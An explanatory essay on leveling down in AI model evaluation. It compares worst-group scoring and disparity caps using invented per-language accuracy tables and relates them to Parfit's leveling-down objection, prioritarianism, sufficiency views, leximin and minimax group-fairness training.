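# Leveling down under worst-group scores and disparity caps in model evaluation

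## Group scores, the two rules, and three ways a gap can shrink

Leveling down means reducing an inequality by making better-off people worse off, with no gain to anyone else. Philosophers discuss it mainly as a problem for theories of equality, but it can also happen with software. A language model rarely works equally well for everyone. For example, it may answer more questions correctly in English than in Amharic. To account for such differences, evaluators commonly either judge a model by its result for the worst-served group or require the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups to stay under a limit.

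A developer can close a gap by making the model worse in English, and someone who looks only at the worst-served group has no reason to object, since that group's result has not changed. How far either rule encourages this depends first on some arithmetic, which needs a little notation.

### One score per group

An evaluation is a set of test items and a way of marking the model's answer to each. The main result reported is usually the average mark over all items. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% accuracy on GMMLU, a general-knowledge test in 42 languages that range from French and German to Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. A model could get that average by scoring close to 94% in every language, or by scoring about 95.1% in 41 languages and 50% in the remaining one. There is no particular reason to think Fable 5.1's scores are that uneven, though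 Anthropic states in the same document that output quality varies by language.

To find out, one sorts the items by language and averages within each. Write s_g for the result in group g. If the group has n_g items and the model gets k_g of them right, then s_g = k_g / n_g. This is the group score, and any way of dividing up the items, or the people served, will produce a set of them. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of research on speech recognition and its relatives, lists studies that divide speakers by accent, dialect, age, gender, race, speech impairment and socioeconomic status. It found that the commonest practice in that field is simply to report the score for each group and leave it there. (Speech researchers mostly count errors, so that lower is better. Here a higher score is always better, and an error rate needs its sign reversed first.)

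### The two rules

To decide whether a model is good enough, or better than a rival, someone has to summarize its column of 42 scores.

Group maximin ranks models by their worst-group score,

W = min over g of s_g,

and a higher W is better. The name is short for maximizing the minimum. Researchers who train models often write the same rule upside down, in terms of error. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, for instance, define it as making the largest group error as small as possible.

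The disparity cap concerns the gap,

D = max over g of s_g − min over g of s_g,

and a model passes only if D ≤ ε, where ε is a limit that somebody has fixed in advance. Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, sets the formulas for W and D side by side in a study of face recognition. One table there has four groups with accuracies of 90%, 88%, 85% and 83%, which gives W = 83 and D = 7. The groups are people whose names begin with A to F, G to L and so on, so nobody should read any social meaning into those seven points.

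D is the highest group score minus W. If the worst group's score rises while the highest score stays the same, W increases by exactly as much as D decreases, which makes the two rules easy to confuse. They differ when the highest score changes. If the best-served group's score falls, D shrinks but W stays the same.

The mathematics does not determine the value of ε. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the literature has no generally accepted threshold beyond which a model counts as unfair. The choice still matters. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) examined COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending, and compared how often its high-risk predictions came true for African-American and Caucasian defendants. The same observed disparity led to different audit conclusions under different tolerances.

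A cap can limit a ratio instead of a difference. According to *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, some auditors of speech recognition systems divide one group's error rate by another's and pass or fail the system based on the result.

### Four models

The table below gives invented figures for four models, each with its accuracy in three languages, in percent. (The fourth always appears as "model D", to keep it apart from the gap.)

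| Model | English | Hindi | Amharic | Mean | Minimum (W) | Gap (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 60 | 76.7 | 60 | 30 |
| B | 66 | 65 | 60 | 63.7 | 60 | 6 |
| C | 80 | 76 | 64 | 73.3 | 64 | 16 |
| D | 58 | 57 | 55 | 56.7 | 55 | 3 |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. Model A dominates model B because Amharic speakers fare the same with either and everyone else fares better with A. Dominance is an attractive test because it requires no view on how much a point in Amharic is worth against a point in English. Choosing between models A and C does require such a view. A is better in English and Hindi while C is better in Amharic, so neither dominates the other.

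Suppose a developer starts with model A and wants a smaller gap. Nobody objects to raising the Amharic score and leaving the other scores unchanged. The other ways all lower at least one group's score.

Going from A to B is pure leveling down: better-off groups lose and no group gains. English loses 24 points, Hindi loses 15, and Amharic gains nothing. Going from A to C is a trade between groups: English loses 10 points and Hindi loses 4, while Amharic gains 4. Going from A to D is general degradation. Every group loses, and the gap shrinks only because English loses more (32 points) than Amharic (5 points).

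Pure leveling down and general degradation are wasteful by definition, in the sense that the developer's original model dominates the final one. A trade is not wasteful in this sense, though it may still be a bad choice. To show that it is, one has to argue about how much the gain is worth.

Tan and colleagues draw nearly the same map for two groups. They take a well-tuned ordinary model as the baseline and sort every alternative by how each group's accuracy changes. An alternative is "optimal" if both groups gain, "sub-optimal" if the disadvantaged group gains and the advantaged group loses (a trade), and "degradation" if both lose. A fourth zone holds models that help the advantaged group at the other's expense. Pure leveling down has no zone of its own. It lies on the border between a trade and degradation, where the disadvantaged group's score is exactly unchanged, and measured scores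 seldom land there. When only degraded models are available, Tan and colleagues pick the one closest to the baseline and ignore the size of the gap, because even a model that guesses at random can have a very small gap.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term "leveling down" more broadly, both for cases where every group ends up worse off and for cases where better-performing groups come down to the level of the rest. They object to a loss to one group that does nothing to bring about a gain for another, and they use a hypothetical cancer-screening system to show how such a loss can be mistaken for part of a trade-off. The system misses more future lung cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Its developer reclassifies some uncertain cases among Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers, and stops when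 further changes would reduce accuracy too much. Because a difference remains, the developer also moves some white patients from high risk to low risk, until the system misses cancers at the same rate in both groups.

White patients ended up worse off and Black patients better off, but the loss to white patients did not help any Black patient. The same could be true of the move from A to C. If the developer could have had a model that scored 90 in English, 80 in Hindi and 64 in Amharic, then the points lost in English and Hindi did nothing for Amharic speakers, and C was a poor choice even for someone who cares a great deal about them. Checking for this requires knowing which other models the developer could have had, as well as the scores before and after.

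Group maximin ranks model C first, ties A with B, and ranks D last. (Leximin, a variant that breaks ties by the second-worst group, would rank A above B.) A ten-point cap passes B and D and fails A and C. But A and C each dominate both B and D, so the cap rejects every model that anyone would want.

A looser cap of 20 points does better, because C passes as well. C also passes a cap that requires the lowest score to be at least 80% of the highest, since 64 is exactly 80% of 80. But C looks much less equal if we divide error rates instead of accuracies, because its error rate is 36% in Amharic and 20% in English, a ratio of 1.8.

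Tan and colleagues report results for two real models that show the same pattern as the invented figures. They tested models that take both images and text on Facet, a set of photographs of people. The task was to tell whether a face was visible, and the groups were men and women. LLaVA-1.6 34B scored 57.97% for its worse-served group, with a gap of 0.72 points, so its better-served group scored 58.69%. Qwen2.5-VL 72B scored 63.79% for its worse-served group, with a gap of 6.04 points. Qwen dominates LLaVA, since even its worse-served group scored about five points above LLaVA's better-served one, but a cap of five points would pass only LLaVA. Nobody leveled anything down here, since these are separate models from different developers, but the example shows that in practice a cap can pass a dominated model and reject the one that dominates it.

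### Diagnosis, ranking and release

Whether any of this does harm depends on how people use the measure. They may use it to find out where a model fails, to rank models, or to set a condition for release.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that measures of equality are useful for warning that a system treats groups differently. They object to using those measures to decide which model to deploy, citing Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They add that researchers often report only the gap, without the group scores, so readers cannot tell whether any group did worse. For example, model B has a gap of six points, but so would a model with scores of 96, 95 and 90.

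Worst-group scores need careful interpretation even when they are used only for diagnosis. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) scored several language models over 24 groups and found that the worst group's loss (a measure of how poor the answers were) exceeded the average loss in every setting. The largest of 24 numbers always exceeds their average unless all 24 are equal, so the size of the excess is more informative than its existence. In consumer finance, the excess was 0.607 on one measure for Llama 4 Scout, and in another domain it was 0.280 for DeepSeek-V4 Pro. The study then used worst-group performance to choose system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before any user interacts with it.

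Group measures are already used to rank systems. *The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (2025) describes a speech-recognition contest that scored each system partly on its average error in the 15 languages where it did worst, a less strict version of group maximin, and partly on the spread of its errors across all languages. The ranking changed with the measure. The entry described in *TalTech Systems for the Interspeech 2025 ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (2025) came first on average error, at 27.4%, but fourth on the 15 worst languages, where its error was 82.5%.

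A ranking can also depend on spread alone. *HALF* (2025), a scheme for comparing language models, includes a test on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. It reports performance on that test separately, but the test's fairness score depends only on how much results vary between groups (their standard deviation), with less variation giving a higher score. This kind of score would rank the four invented models in the order D, B, C, A, the exact reverse of their ranking by mean accuracy.

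Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022) is the clearest example of a release condition. It tells product teams to set release criteria for quality of service across demographic groups. For each metric, the team must document "any target minimum performance level for all groups" and the largest absolute or relative difference it will aim to allow. The word "any" suggests that the minimum, a floor, is optional, while the limit on differences, a disparity cap, is required. A team that misses its targets must reconsider the design, record any factors that justify the shortfall, such as background noise in speech recognition, and tell customers about it, but the miss does not by itself block a release. The standard tells teams to improve performance for groups below the minimum. For differences, it says only to minimize them, and it acknowledges that it is "seldom clear" how to make the tradeoffs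 involved. With a floor of 60 and a cap of ten points, model A would miss its targets and model B would meet them.

Each rule can be judged by whether it rewards, tolerates or forbids leveling down. A rule rewards a change if the changed model ranks higher or passes where the old one failed. It tolerates a change that doesn't affect the model's rank or whether it passes, and forbids one that makes the model rank lower or fail where the old one passed. Group maximin tolerates the move from A to B because both models score 60 in Amharic, while a ten-point cap rewards it. The philosopher Derek Parfit's leveling-down objection is directed at the view that a smaller gap has value even when nobody gains from it.

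The answer can also depend on how the same measure is used. If a developer moves from model B to model D, the gap falls from six points to three. When the ten-point cap is a release condition, this change is allowed but gains the developer nothing, since both models pass. A leaderboard that ranked models by gap size would reward the change, and would keep rewarding such changes until the gap reached zero.

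## The leveling-down objection and the replies to it

The most direct defense of a leaderboard that ranks models by gap size would be that inequality is bad in itself, so reducing it always does some good. Philosophers debated this claim long before anyone compared language models by group, and much of the debate is still about an argument by Derek Parfit.

### Why equality might matter

*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit 1995), the text of a 1991 lecture, opens with an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. In the city the handicapped child could get special treatment, while in the suburbs the healthy child would flourish. Parfit put figures on a choice of this kind, with the healthy child at level 20 and the other at 10 in the city, and at 25 and 9 in the suburbs. Choosing the city leaves the healthy child five units worse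 off and the other child one unit better off.

This is a trade between groups, with one child in each group. A parent might choose the city because it narrows the gap from 16 to 10, or because the child who gains is the one who is worse off. Both reasons support the city here, but when a gap narrows and nobody gains, only the first reason applies.

Parfit stipulated that each unit is an equal benefit to whoever receives it, but equal gains in accuracy need not be equally beneficial. Five more points in Amharic might make a model usable for the first time, or make no difference that anyone notices.

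Parfit then distinguished two kinds of egalitarian. Telic egalitarians (from the Greek for "end") accept what he called the Principle of Equality, that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. Deontic egalitarians think we should sometimes aim for equality, but for some other moral reason, usually that unequal treatment is unjust. If nobody caused an inequality and nobody could have prevented it, deontic egalitarians see no injustice in it, though telic egalitarians may still think it bad.

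The words "in itself" matter because inequality also has bad effects, such as envy or the power of some people over others. Parfit removed these effects in his Divided World case, where half of humanity lives on each side of the Atlantic and neither half knows that the other exists. In one version, half the people are at 100 and half at 200. In the other, everyone is at 140. The average is higher in the unequal version (150), but some people will still think the equal one better. If their reason is the inequality, they can't appeal to envy or domination, so they must think that inequality is bad in itself.

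A pure egalitarian would care about nothing else. Parfit thought that most of us are pluralists, who give weight both to equality and to how well off people are, and he separated the positions with three outcomes:

| Outcome | Worse-off half | Better-off half | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| 2 | 199 | 200 | 199.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 101 | 200 | 150.5 | 99 |

A pure egalitarian would rank outcome 1 best of the three, and a utilitarian, who counts only the total, would rank it worst. Most pluralists would put it between the other two, because outcome 2 gives up almost no equality for a large gain and outcome 3 gives up a great deal of equality for a tiny one. Parfit thought a pluralist might be unsure how to compare everyone at 150 with half at 200 and half at somewhere from about 120 to 150. He conceded that pluralists have no principled way to fix the weights,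 and anyone who has to pick a value for ε is in a similar position.

### The objection

Suppose that the better-off people suffer some misfortune that brings them down to everyone else's level. Nobody gains, but the inequality is gone. Parfit's leveling-down objection can be set out in steps:

1. If inequality is bad in itself, then whenever an inequality disappears, the outcome is better in one respect, however this came about.
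2. An inequality can disappear because some people lose and nobody gains.
3. So if inequality is bad in itself, an outcome can be better in one respect when some people have lost and nobody has gained.
4. But such an outcome is not better in any respect.
5. So inequality is not bad in itself.

Nearly all the dispute is about step 4, the claim that leveling down is not better in any respect. Most egalitarians accept the weaker claim that it makes things worse all things considered. In Parfit's example, someone removes the eyes of the sighted only to make everyone equal, not to give them to the blind. A pluralist can call this monstrous because the loss of sight matters far more than the gain in equality. But a telic egalitarian who regrets natural inequalities must also say that it would be better in one respect, and Parfit expected many readers to find that impossible to believe.

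The same is true of the earlier move from model A to model B, which did not help Amharic speakers. Someone who thinks gaps between groups are bad in themselves must say that this change was good in some respect, even if they condemn it overall.

Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, gave a harsher version, in which everyone becomes much worse off but the better-off people lose more. For example, some people have good eyesight and others are partly blind, and then everyone becomes completely blind. This general degradation also harms the people whom egalitarians most want to help, yet the Principle of Equality still counts the result as better in one respect.

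Deontic egalitarians can avoid both versions of the objection by holding that we have a reason to remove an inequality only when doing so benefits the people who are worse off. The drawback is that they can't say the Divided World would be better if it were equal, because nobody there has done anything wrong.

### Can an outcome be better if it is better for nobody?

The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts the objection's description of egalitarians but denies that it is a problem. His paper *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* traces the objection's appeal to an assumption he calls the Slogan: one situation can't be better or worse than another in any way unless it is in some way better or worse for somebody. If the Slogan were true, step 4 would follow. Temkin thinks it is false and offers two kinds of counterexample.

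In one case, a generation can have children now and use up its resources, or wait a few years and conserve them. If it waits, different children will be born. The children born under the wasteful policy have worse lives than the other children would have had, but they would not otherwise have existed, so the policy is not worse for them, and it is better for their parents. The Slogan therefore implies that the wasteful policy is in no way worse, though most people think it is.

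The other kind of case concerns desert. Imagine an afterlife in which mass murderers do better than saints, although nobody does worse than they would have in a more just arrangement. Many people would find something bad about this. John Broome, another philosopher, replied that the injustice is bad for the saints, so it has a victim. Temkin responded by imagining a world that contains only sinners, all of them living as well as saints deserve to. It's hard to believe that the injustice in this world is bad for the sinners. Broome denied that this world contains any injustice, since he took desert to concern only how people fare relative to one another. Temkin thinks desert also sets an absolute level, which is why a punishment can be too severe even if worse criminals get harsher ones.

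These cases count strongly against the Slogan, but it is less clear that they defend the Principle of Equality. Someone can believe that murderers deserve to suffer and still see nothing good in blinding the sighted. Parfit had already said in his lecture that the assumption behind the Slogan was weaker than the objection and could not strengthen it. In 2012 he repeated that the objection requires only the judgment that nothing is improved when misfortune makes everyone equally badly off, not a general claim about what can make outcomes better.

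The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) illustrates this response, which it credits to Nils Holtug, with two outcomes for four people. In the first their levels are 1, 1, 5 and 5, and in the second they are 3, 7, 10 and 15. The gap is much smaller in the first, so an egalitarian could call it better in one respect. But everyone is worse off in it, including the two at the bottom, and even to someone who has never heard of the Slogan, it seems odd that a concern about distribution should count in its favor.

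Temkin still maintains that anyone who gives up the Slogan has no argument left, only a heartfelt denial. He says that a world in which everyone is blind is better in one respect, fairness, than a world in which only some people are. Neither side can argue much further. The cases about desert do not help defend a disparity cap, because English speakers have done nothing to deserve a worse model.

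### Weighing equality, or attaching a condition to it

Temkin is also a pluralist, and pluralism is the reply that egalitarians give most often. It holds that leveling down is better in one respect but much worse in others, so nobody should do it. Parfit called egalitarians moderate if they think leveling down always makes the outcome worse on balance, and strong if they think it sometimes makes it better.

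Parfit showed that, on the moderate view, equality can sometimes outweigh a gain in total benefits. If everyone starts at 100 and half the people rise to 101, then 110, then 200, inequality grows at each stage, but only because the benefits grow too, so a moderate can consistently approve of every stage. A moderate can still reject an outcome with half at 70 and half at 200, even though the average rises to 135, because the worse-off half has lost 30 so that the others could gain 100.

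Parfit replied in 2012 that a moral theory can reach the right verdicts and still be wrong about which facts count in favor of an outcome. For example, many people would reject a theory that condemned torture but counted the torturer's enjoyment as a small point in favor of it. Parfit did not call the objection decisive, however. He wrote that it had "considerable force", but that it was not absurd to claim that equal misery is better in one respect. He suggested that people who can't believe this may have misdescribed their own convictions, and had cared all along about those who were badly off.

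Thomas Christiano disputes step 1 instead. Weber (2014), in *Prioritarianism*, reports his argument that a belief in equality with respect to some good implies that more of the good is better than less. If so, the leveled-down outcome is not better even in purely egalitarian terms. This may be a reasonable account of what people want when they want equality, but it doesn't answer the objection for the gap D, which doesn't depend on how high the scores are.

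A telic view can also include the condition about benefits. Andrew Mason defends such a view, conditional egalitarianism, on which equality is valuable in itself but only when it benefits someone. Holtug argues that this does not give egalitarians a plausible reply to the objection. Weber describes a sequence of changes that shows one difficulty, and we can add figures to it. Half the people are at 100 and half at 200. First, the people at 200 drop to 95 while the others rise to 105. Then everyone moves to 100. Each change reduces inequality and benefits someone, so each meets the condition. But together the changes take half the people from 200 to 100 and leave the other half at 100.

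A conditional egalitarian must therefore either admit that leveling down can be better with respect to equality, or say that two improvements in that respect can add up to no improvement. Developers could face a similar problem in practice if they compare each release only with the previous one and check only whether some group gained, because two updates that each pass can together amount to pure leveling down.

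### Priority and sufficiency

Parfit's alternative was to give up on equality but keep the concern for the worse off. On what he called the Priority View, "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". A benefit to a badly-off person matters more because of that person's own level, not because others are better off. Parfit compared this to people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if no one were lower down.

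The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard formal version, which ranks outcomes by the sum

V = g(w_1) + g(w_2) + … + g(w_N),

where w_i is the well-being of person i. The function g always rises, so more well-being is always better, but it rises less and less steeply, so a unit counts for less the more a person already has. The square root is an example. Suppose one person is at 100 and another at 200. V is 10 + 14.1 = 24.1. If the better-off person falls to 100, V drops to 20. It would drop for any other permitted choice of g as well, and no separate term for equality registers an improvement.

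Giving priority to the worse off does not always favor the more equal outcome. With the square root, the unequal version of the Divided World scores 24.1 per pair of people and the equal version 23.7. A logarithm also ranks the unequal version higher, by a narrow margin. The equal version scores higher only if the priority is stronger, as with g(w) = −1/w. "Priority to the worse off" is thus a family of rules that give the same verdict on pure leveling down but can rank trades between groups differently.

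Ingmar Persson argues that the priority view is in no better position than egalitarianism. In Temkin's reconstruction of one version of the argument, anyone moved by the Slogan should also think that a change improves an outcome only by as much as it benefits people. Prioritarians deny this. They say that giving ten units of benefit to a badly-off person improves the outcome more than giving the same benefit to a well-off person. So they, like egalitarians, believe in a kind of value that does not reduce to what is good for people. This seems right, but it matters only to someone who, unlike Parfit, became a prioritarian because of the Slogan.

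Persson also argues that leveling down raises the average moral value of the benefits that remain, because it destroys the benefits that counted least. In the square-root example, value per unit of well-being rises from 0.08 to 0.10. Weber replies that prioritarians care about the total and attach no final value to the average. A leveled-down population might also be taller on average, and that would not count against prioritarianism either. Campbell Brown makes the related claim that prioritarians must call the leveled-down outcome better in respect of equality. Weber similarly replies that equality has no final value for prioritarians.

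The more serious complaint is that the priority view leaves out something people care about. Temkin imagines space travelers who can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet that needs it. He thinks the travelers should be willing to give up more to do this if the planet's inhabitants are the worst off in the universe than if they are the best off, even though the inhabitants' absolute level is the same in both cases. Prioritarians must value the benefit equally, though, as the encyclopedia notes, they can regret that in the second case the minerals can't go to someone worse off. Similarly, for a model with 60% accuracy in Amharic, a prioritarian values a one-point gain in Amharic equally whether English accuracy is 90% or 66%.

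The sufficiency view gives special weight to people who fall below a threshold for having enough. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares outcomes first by how people fare up to the threshold, and uses what they have above it only to break ties. If accuracy is the good and the threshold is 60, models A and B tie at the first stage, since no group in either model is below 60. The second stage adds up the scores, and A wins with 230 against 191 for B.

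This version therefore also ranks leveling down as a loss, but only because of the tie-breaker. With a floor alone, both models would pass and rank equally. The view also has its own problem, which is that the smallest loss to one person below the threshold outweighs any gain to any number of people above it.

### From people to classifiers

Writers on algorithms found the same structure in rules that require a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to treat groups equally. Thomsen's *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm* considers three such rules, which require the same rate of positive results, the same accuracy, or the same mix of false positives and false negatives across groups. For each rule he describes a hospital that uses software to tell malignant tumors from benign ones, where both missing a cancer and treating a healthy patient do harm.

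If half the tumors in the majority group are malignant but only a fifth of those in the minority group are, perfectly accurate software will give the two groups different rates of positive results. Only misdiagnosis could make the rates equal. In a second case, the software is right for 99% of majority patients and 95% of minority patients, and nobody can improve its accuracy for the minority. Equal accuracy then requires misdiagnosing more majority patients. In a third case, the software is equally accurate for both groups, but missed cancers are fatal only for majority patients, so it errs toward false alarms for them. Matching the minority's mix of errors would mean missing more of the deadly cancers without helping any minority patient.

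Thomsen concludes that there is no moral reason to pursue any of these forms of parity for its own sake. This conclusion concerns reasons for action, whereas Parfit's objection concerned the value of outcomes. Both rest on the same kind of judgment, though, and a reader who agrees with Temkin about blindness might dispute that judgment here too.

Thomsen replies that egalitarians care about how whole lives go, whereas a parity rule compares groups on one measurement. The rule also applies in the same way whichever group is behind. If a language model did worse in Norwegian than in Swahili, a loss to Swahili speakers would count as progress under a limit on the gap, and hardly any egalitarian would welcome that. The intrinsic value of equality therefore can't justify a cap on the gap between group scores without a further argument that those scores track how well off people are.

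Thomsen proposes asking whether a system causes harm instead of whether it achieves parity. In the case with 99% and 95%, the answer depends on what else the hospital could have used. If better training would have raised the 95% without lowering the majority's score, the software harms the minority patients it misdiagnoses. If nothing could have raised it, the gap between the groups is not evidence of harm. Two systems with identical scores can therefore deserve different judgments, even though their W and D are the same.

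Mittelstadt and colleagues apply the objection to the whole field of fairness in machine learning. Most researchers in the field, they write, take fairness to mean reducing gaps between demographic groups while preserving as much of the original accuracy as possible. The measures in use don't distinguish closing a gap by raising the worse-off group from closing it by lowering the better-off group. Mittelstadt and colleagues call the result "strict egalitarianism by default". Much of the criticism is in the words "by default", since a researcher who picks a formula may adopt a contested moral view without arguing for it. "Strict" fits less well, because a pure egalitarian would give no weight to accuracy, which these researchers try to preserve.

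Defenders of parity can also read it as a deontic requirement, a duty that whoever builds or uses the classifier owes to the people it classifies. They then don't have to claim that a smaller gap is a better state of affairs. This reading suits algorithmic fairness in some ways. A developer, unlike the ocean in the Divided World, is an agent who makes choices about training data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* also notes that some writers already treat algorithmic fairness as a comparative matter.

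But comparison alone doesn't rule out leveling down. Parfit observed that if we treated everyone equally unjustly, there would be no comparative injustice. To escape the objection, the deontic egalitarian must add either that narrowing the gap has to benefit the people who are worse off, or that they have a claim to come up to the level of others but no claim that others come down. A disparity cap includes neither condition, because it checks only the final gap and not who gained. The deontic reading can explain why a developer should care about unequal scores, but it supports a different rule from a disparity cap.

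### When the egalitarian is a rule

Parfit and the moderate egalitarians disagree about whether leveling down is good in one respect. Much of this dispute disappears when the question is which model to choose, because a selection rule produces only a ranking or a pass/fail verdict, neither of which includes that judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem that every prioritarian ranking can also be written as total well-being minus some measure of inequality. A prioritarian and an egalitarian could therefore rank every pair of models the same way and differ only in their reasons.

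The important test for a rule is whether it ever ranks a model above one that dominates it. Moderate egalitarians, prioritarians and people who hold the two-stage sufficiency view all say it never should. Strong egalitarians say it sometimes should, if the gain in equality is large enough compared with the loss.

A binding disparity cap goes further than strong egalitarians need to. In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) note that researchers often pose fairness as an optimization problem, with high predictive performance as the goal and a quantitative fairness condition as the constraint. Performance then matters only among the models that satisfy the constraint, which is why the ten-point cap rejected model A and passed model D. No improvement in English can make up for an eleventh point of gap, and a higher English score may only widen the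 gap. The pluralist's defense was that other values outweigh equality when leveling down is the only way to achieve it, but a binding cap doesn't allow equality to be weighed against other values.

One could defend a disparity cap as a constraint. We don't let a hospital violate a patient's rights because it gets better results elsewhere, and if unequal service is an injustice, perhaps developers shouldn't be able to offset it with other benefits either. But the worse-served group's claim is most plausibly a claim to better service, and passing the cap does not show that anyone has met that claim. (Relational egalitarians may have other grounds for a limit, since they care that people stand as equals rather than hold equal shares, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) explains.) A cap that officials can override for documented reasons, as Microsoft's standard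 allows, is easier to defend, because officials can weigh competing considerations when deciding whether to override it.

The obvious repair is to do the weighing inside the rule. Instead of a cap, score each model by its mean minus a penalty for the gap,

mean − λD,

where λ sets how much equality counts. With λ = 0.4, model A scores 64.7 and model B scores 61.3, so the rule gets that pair right. But now lower A's English accuracy from 90 to 80 and change nothing else. The mean falls to 73.3, the gap falls to 20, and the score rises to 65.3. The rule has rewarded pure leveling down.

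If one group alone has the highest score, taking a point from it lowers the gap by a full point but lowers the mean of n groups by only 1/n. Leveling down therefore raises the overall score whenever λ is greater than 1/n. If λ is smaller than 1/n, no dominated model can score higher than the model that dominates it, so the rule is moderate in Parfit's sense. The limit is 1/3 for three languages and about 0.024 for the 42 languages of GMMLU. To avoid rewarding leveling down on GMMLU, a developer could count a full point of the gap as worth no more than about a fortieth of a point of average accuracy. A prioritarian sum has no such limit, because taking a point from any group lowers the sum, however many groups there are.

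## How ranking by the worst group treats losses to other groups

Taking a point from a model's English score always lowers a prioritarian sum, but it leaves the worst-group score unchanged unless English is, or becomes, the worst-served language. Under group maximin, most losses to better-off groups therefore don't change a model's score. Pure leveling down never raises that score, though, as a short proof shows.

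### A dominated model can tie but not win

Suppose model X dominates model Y, so that X scores at least as high as Y for every group. Let h be the group that X serves worst. Then

W(X) = s_h(X) ≥ s_h(Y) ≥ W(Y).

The first inequality holds because X dominates Y, and the second because no score in Y is below Y's minimum. So a developer who replaces X with Y can never move up the ranking.

The two models can still tie, as A and B do at 60. They cannot tie if X is better than Y for every group, because then s_h(X) is strictly higher than s_h(Y). So making a model worse for every group, as in the move from A to D, always lowers its rank.

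Optimization theory calls this partial protection weak Pareto optimality. According to *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025), a model is weakly Pareto optimal if no other model does better on every objective. Any model with the highest available W meets this condition, since a model that did better for every group would have a higher W. But another model may still dominate it by doing better for some groups and equally well for the rest.

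A tie on W does not by itself give a developer a reason to choose B over A, but keeping English at 90 and Hindi at 80 may cost money. Suppose a developer compresses model A to make it cheaper to run, and the result is model B. Avoiding the losses would have taken more computing power, or more training data and testing in both languages. On a leaderboard sorted by W, that spending would not improve the developer's rank, because English can fall by 30 points and Hindi by 20 without changing W.

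Paying customers would probably notice a 24-point loss in English, so English has some protection that does not depend on the rule. Languages in the middle of a long list are probably the most exposed, because they have too few paying users for the developer to worry about and scores too high to affect W. In a test of 42 languages with a single lowest score, the other 41 scores can each fall somewhat without changing W.

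### Breaking the tie

Leximin deals with ties by comparing whole lists of scores, sorted from lowest to highest:

| Model | Lowest | Second-lowest | Highest | Leximin rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 64 | 76 | 80 | 1 |
| A | 60 | 80 | 90 | 2 |
| B | 60 | 65 | 66 | 3 |
| D | 55 | 57 | 58 | 4 |

C ranks first because of its 64 in Amharic. A and B have the same lowest score, so the second-lowest decides, and A's 80 beats B's 65. Leximin always ranks a model above any model it dominates. When both models' scores are sorted from lowest to highest, each of the dominating model's scores is at least as high as the other model's score in the same position, and at least one is higher, so the first difference favors the dominating model.

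Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, turned leximin into a training goal. They point out that with more than two groups, many models can achieve the lowest possible worst-group error but differ greatly in their error on the other groups. They ask why a developer who cares about disadvantaged groups should stop after helping only one.

Diana and colleagues also found that leximin can be unstable. In a version of their example, one classifier has error rates of 50%, 50% and 0% for three groups, and another has 51%, 0% and 50%. The developer may also choose between them at random for each case. Leximin picks the first classifier, because any use of the second pushes the worst error above 50%. If the developer slightly misjudges the lowest achievable worst error and accepts 50.5%, leximin instead uses each classifier half the time. The errors are then 50.5%,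 25% and 25%, and leximin prefers this mixture because the second-highest error falls from 50% to 25%. A half-point mistake about the first group's error therefore raises the third group's error from zero to 25%. To avoid this instability, Diana and colleagues designed an approximate version of leximin to replace the exact one.

A more ordinary weakness is that the tie-break applies only when the worst scores are exactly equal. If model B scored 60.1 in Amharic instead of 60, leximin would rank it above A without comparing their English or Hindi scores. Moving from A to B would then be a trade between groups, with English losing 24 points and Hindi 15 while Amharic gains 0.1.

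### No limit on the price

Group maximin and leximin don't limit how much other groups may lose when the worst group gains. A model E that scores 61 in all three languages would rank above model A under both rules, even though English speakers lose 29 points, Hindi speakers lose 19, and Amharic speakers gain one. The mean falls from 76.7 to 61. E would still rank above A if Amharic speakers gained only a hundredth of a point.

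E isn't leveling down in the strict sense, because somebody gained. An objection to it has to be based on the size of the losses, which group maximin doesn't take into account. A developer judged only by W has a reason to make such trades, whereas the rule merely permits the move from A to B.

### Training for the worst-served group

Developers can also use group maximin as a training goal. They usually call this minimax, because they state it in terms of error or loss. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, give an algorithm with four steps:

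1. Give each group a weight equal to its share of the data.
2. Train a model that minimizes the weighted sum of the group errors.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × its error), where η sets the size of the step.
4. Train again with the new weights, and repeat.

The final product is a random choice among all the models trained along the way.

Model A's error rates are 10% in English, 20% in Hindi and 40% in Amharic. If the three weights start equal and η is 1, one round changes their shares to 29%, 32% and 39%. If the errors stayed the same for ten rounds, Amharic would have 84% of the weight and English 4%. In practice the errors change as the weights do. Diana and colleagues describe the process as a game between a learner, who trains the models, and a regulator, who sets the weights. They prove that it converges on the minimax solution if the learner can solve each weighted problem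 exactly. For most classification problems nobody can do this efficiently, so for those the method is a heuristic.

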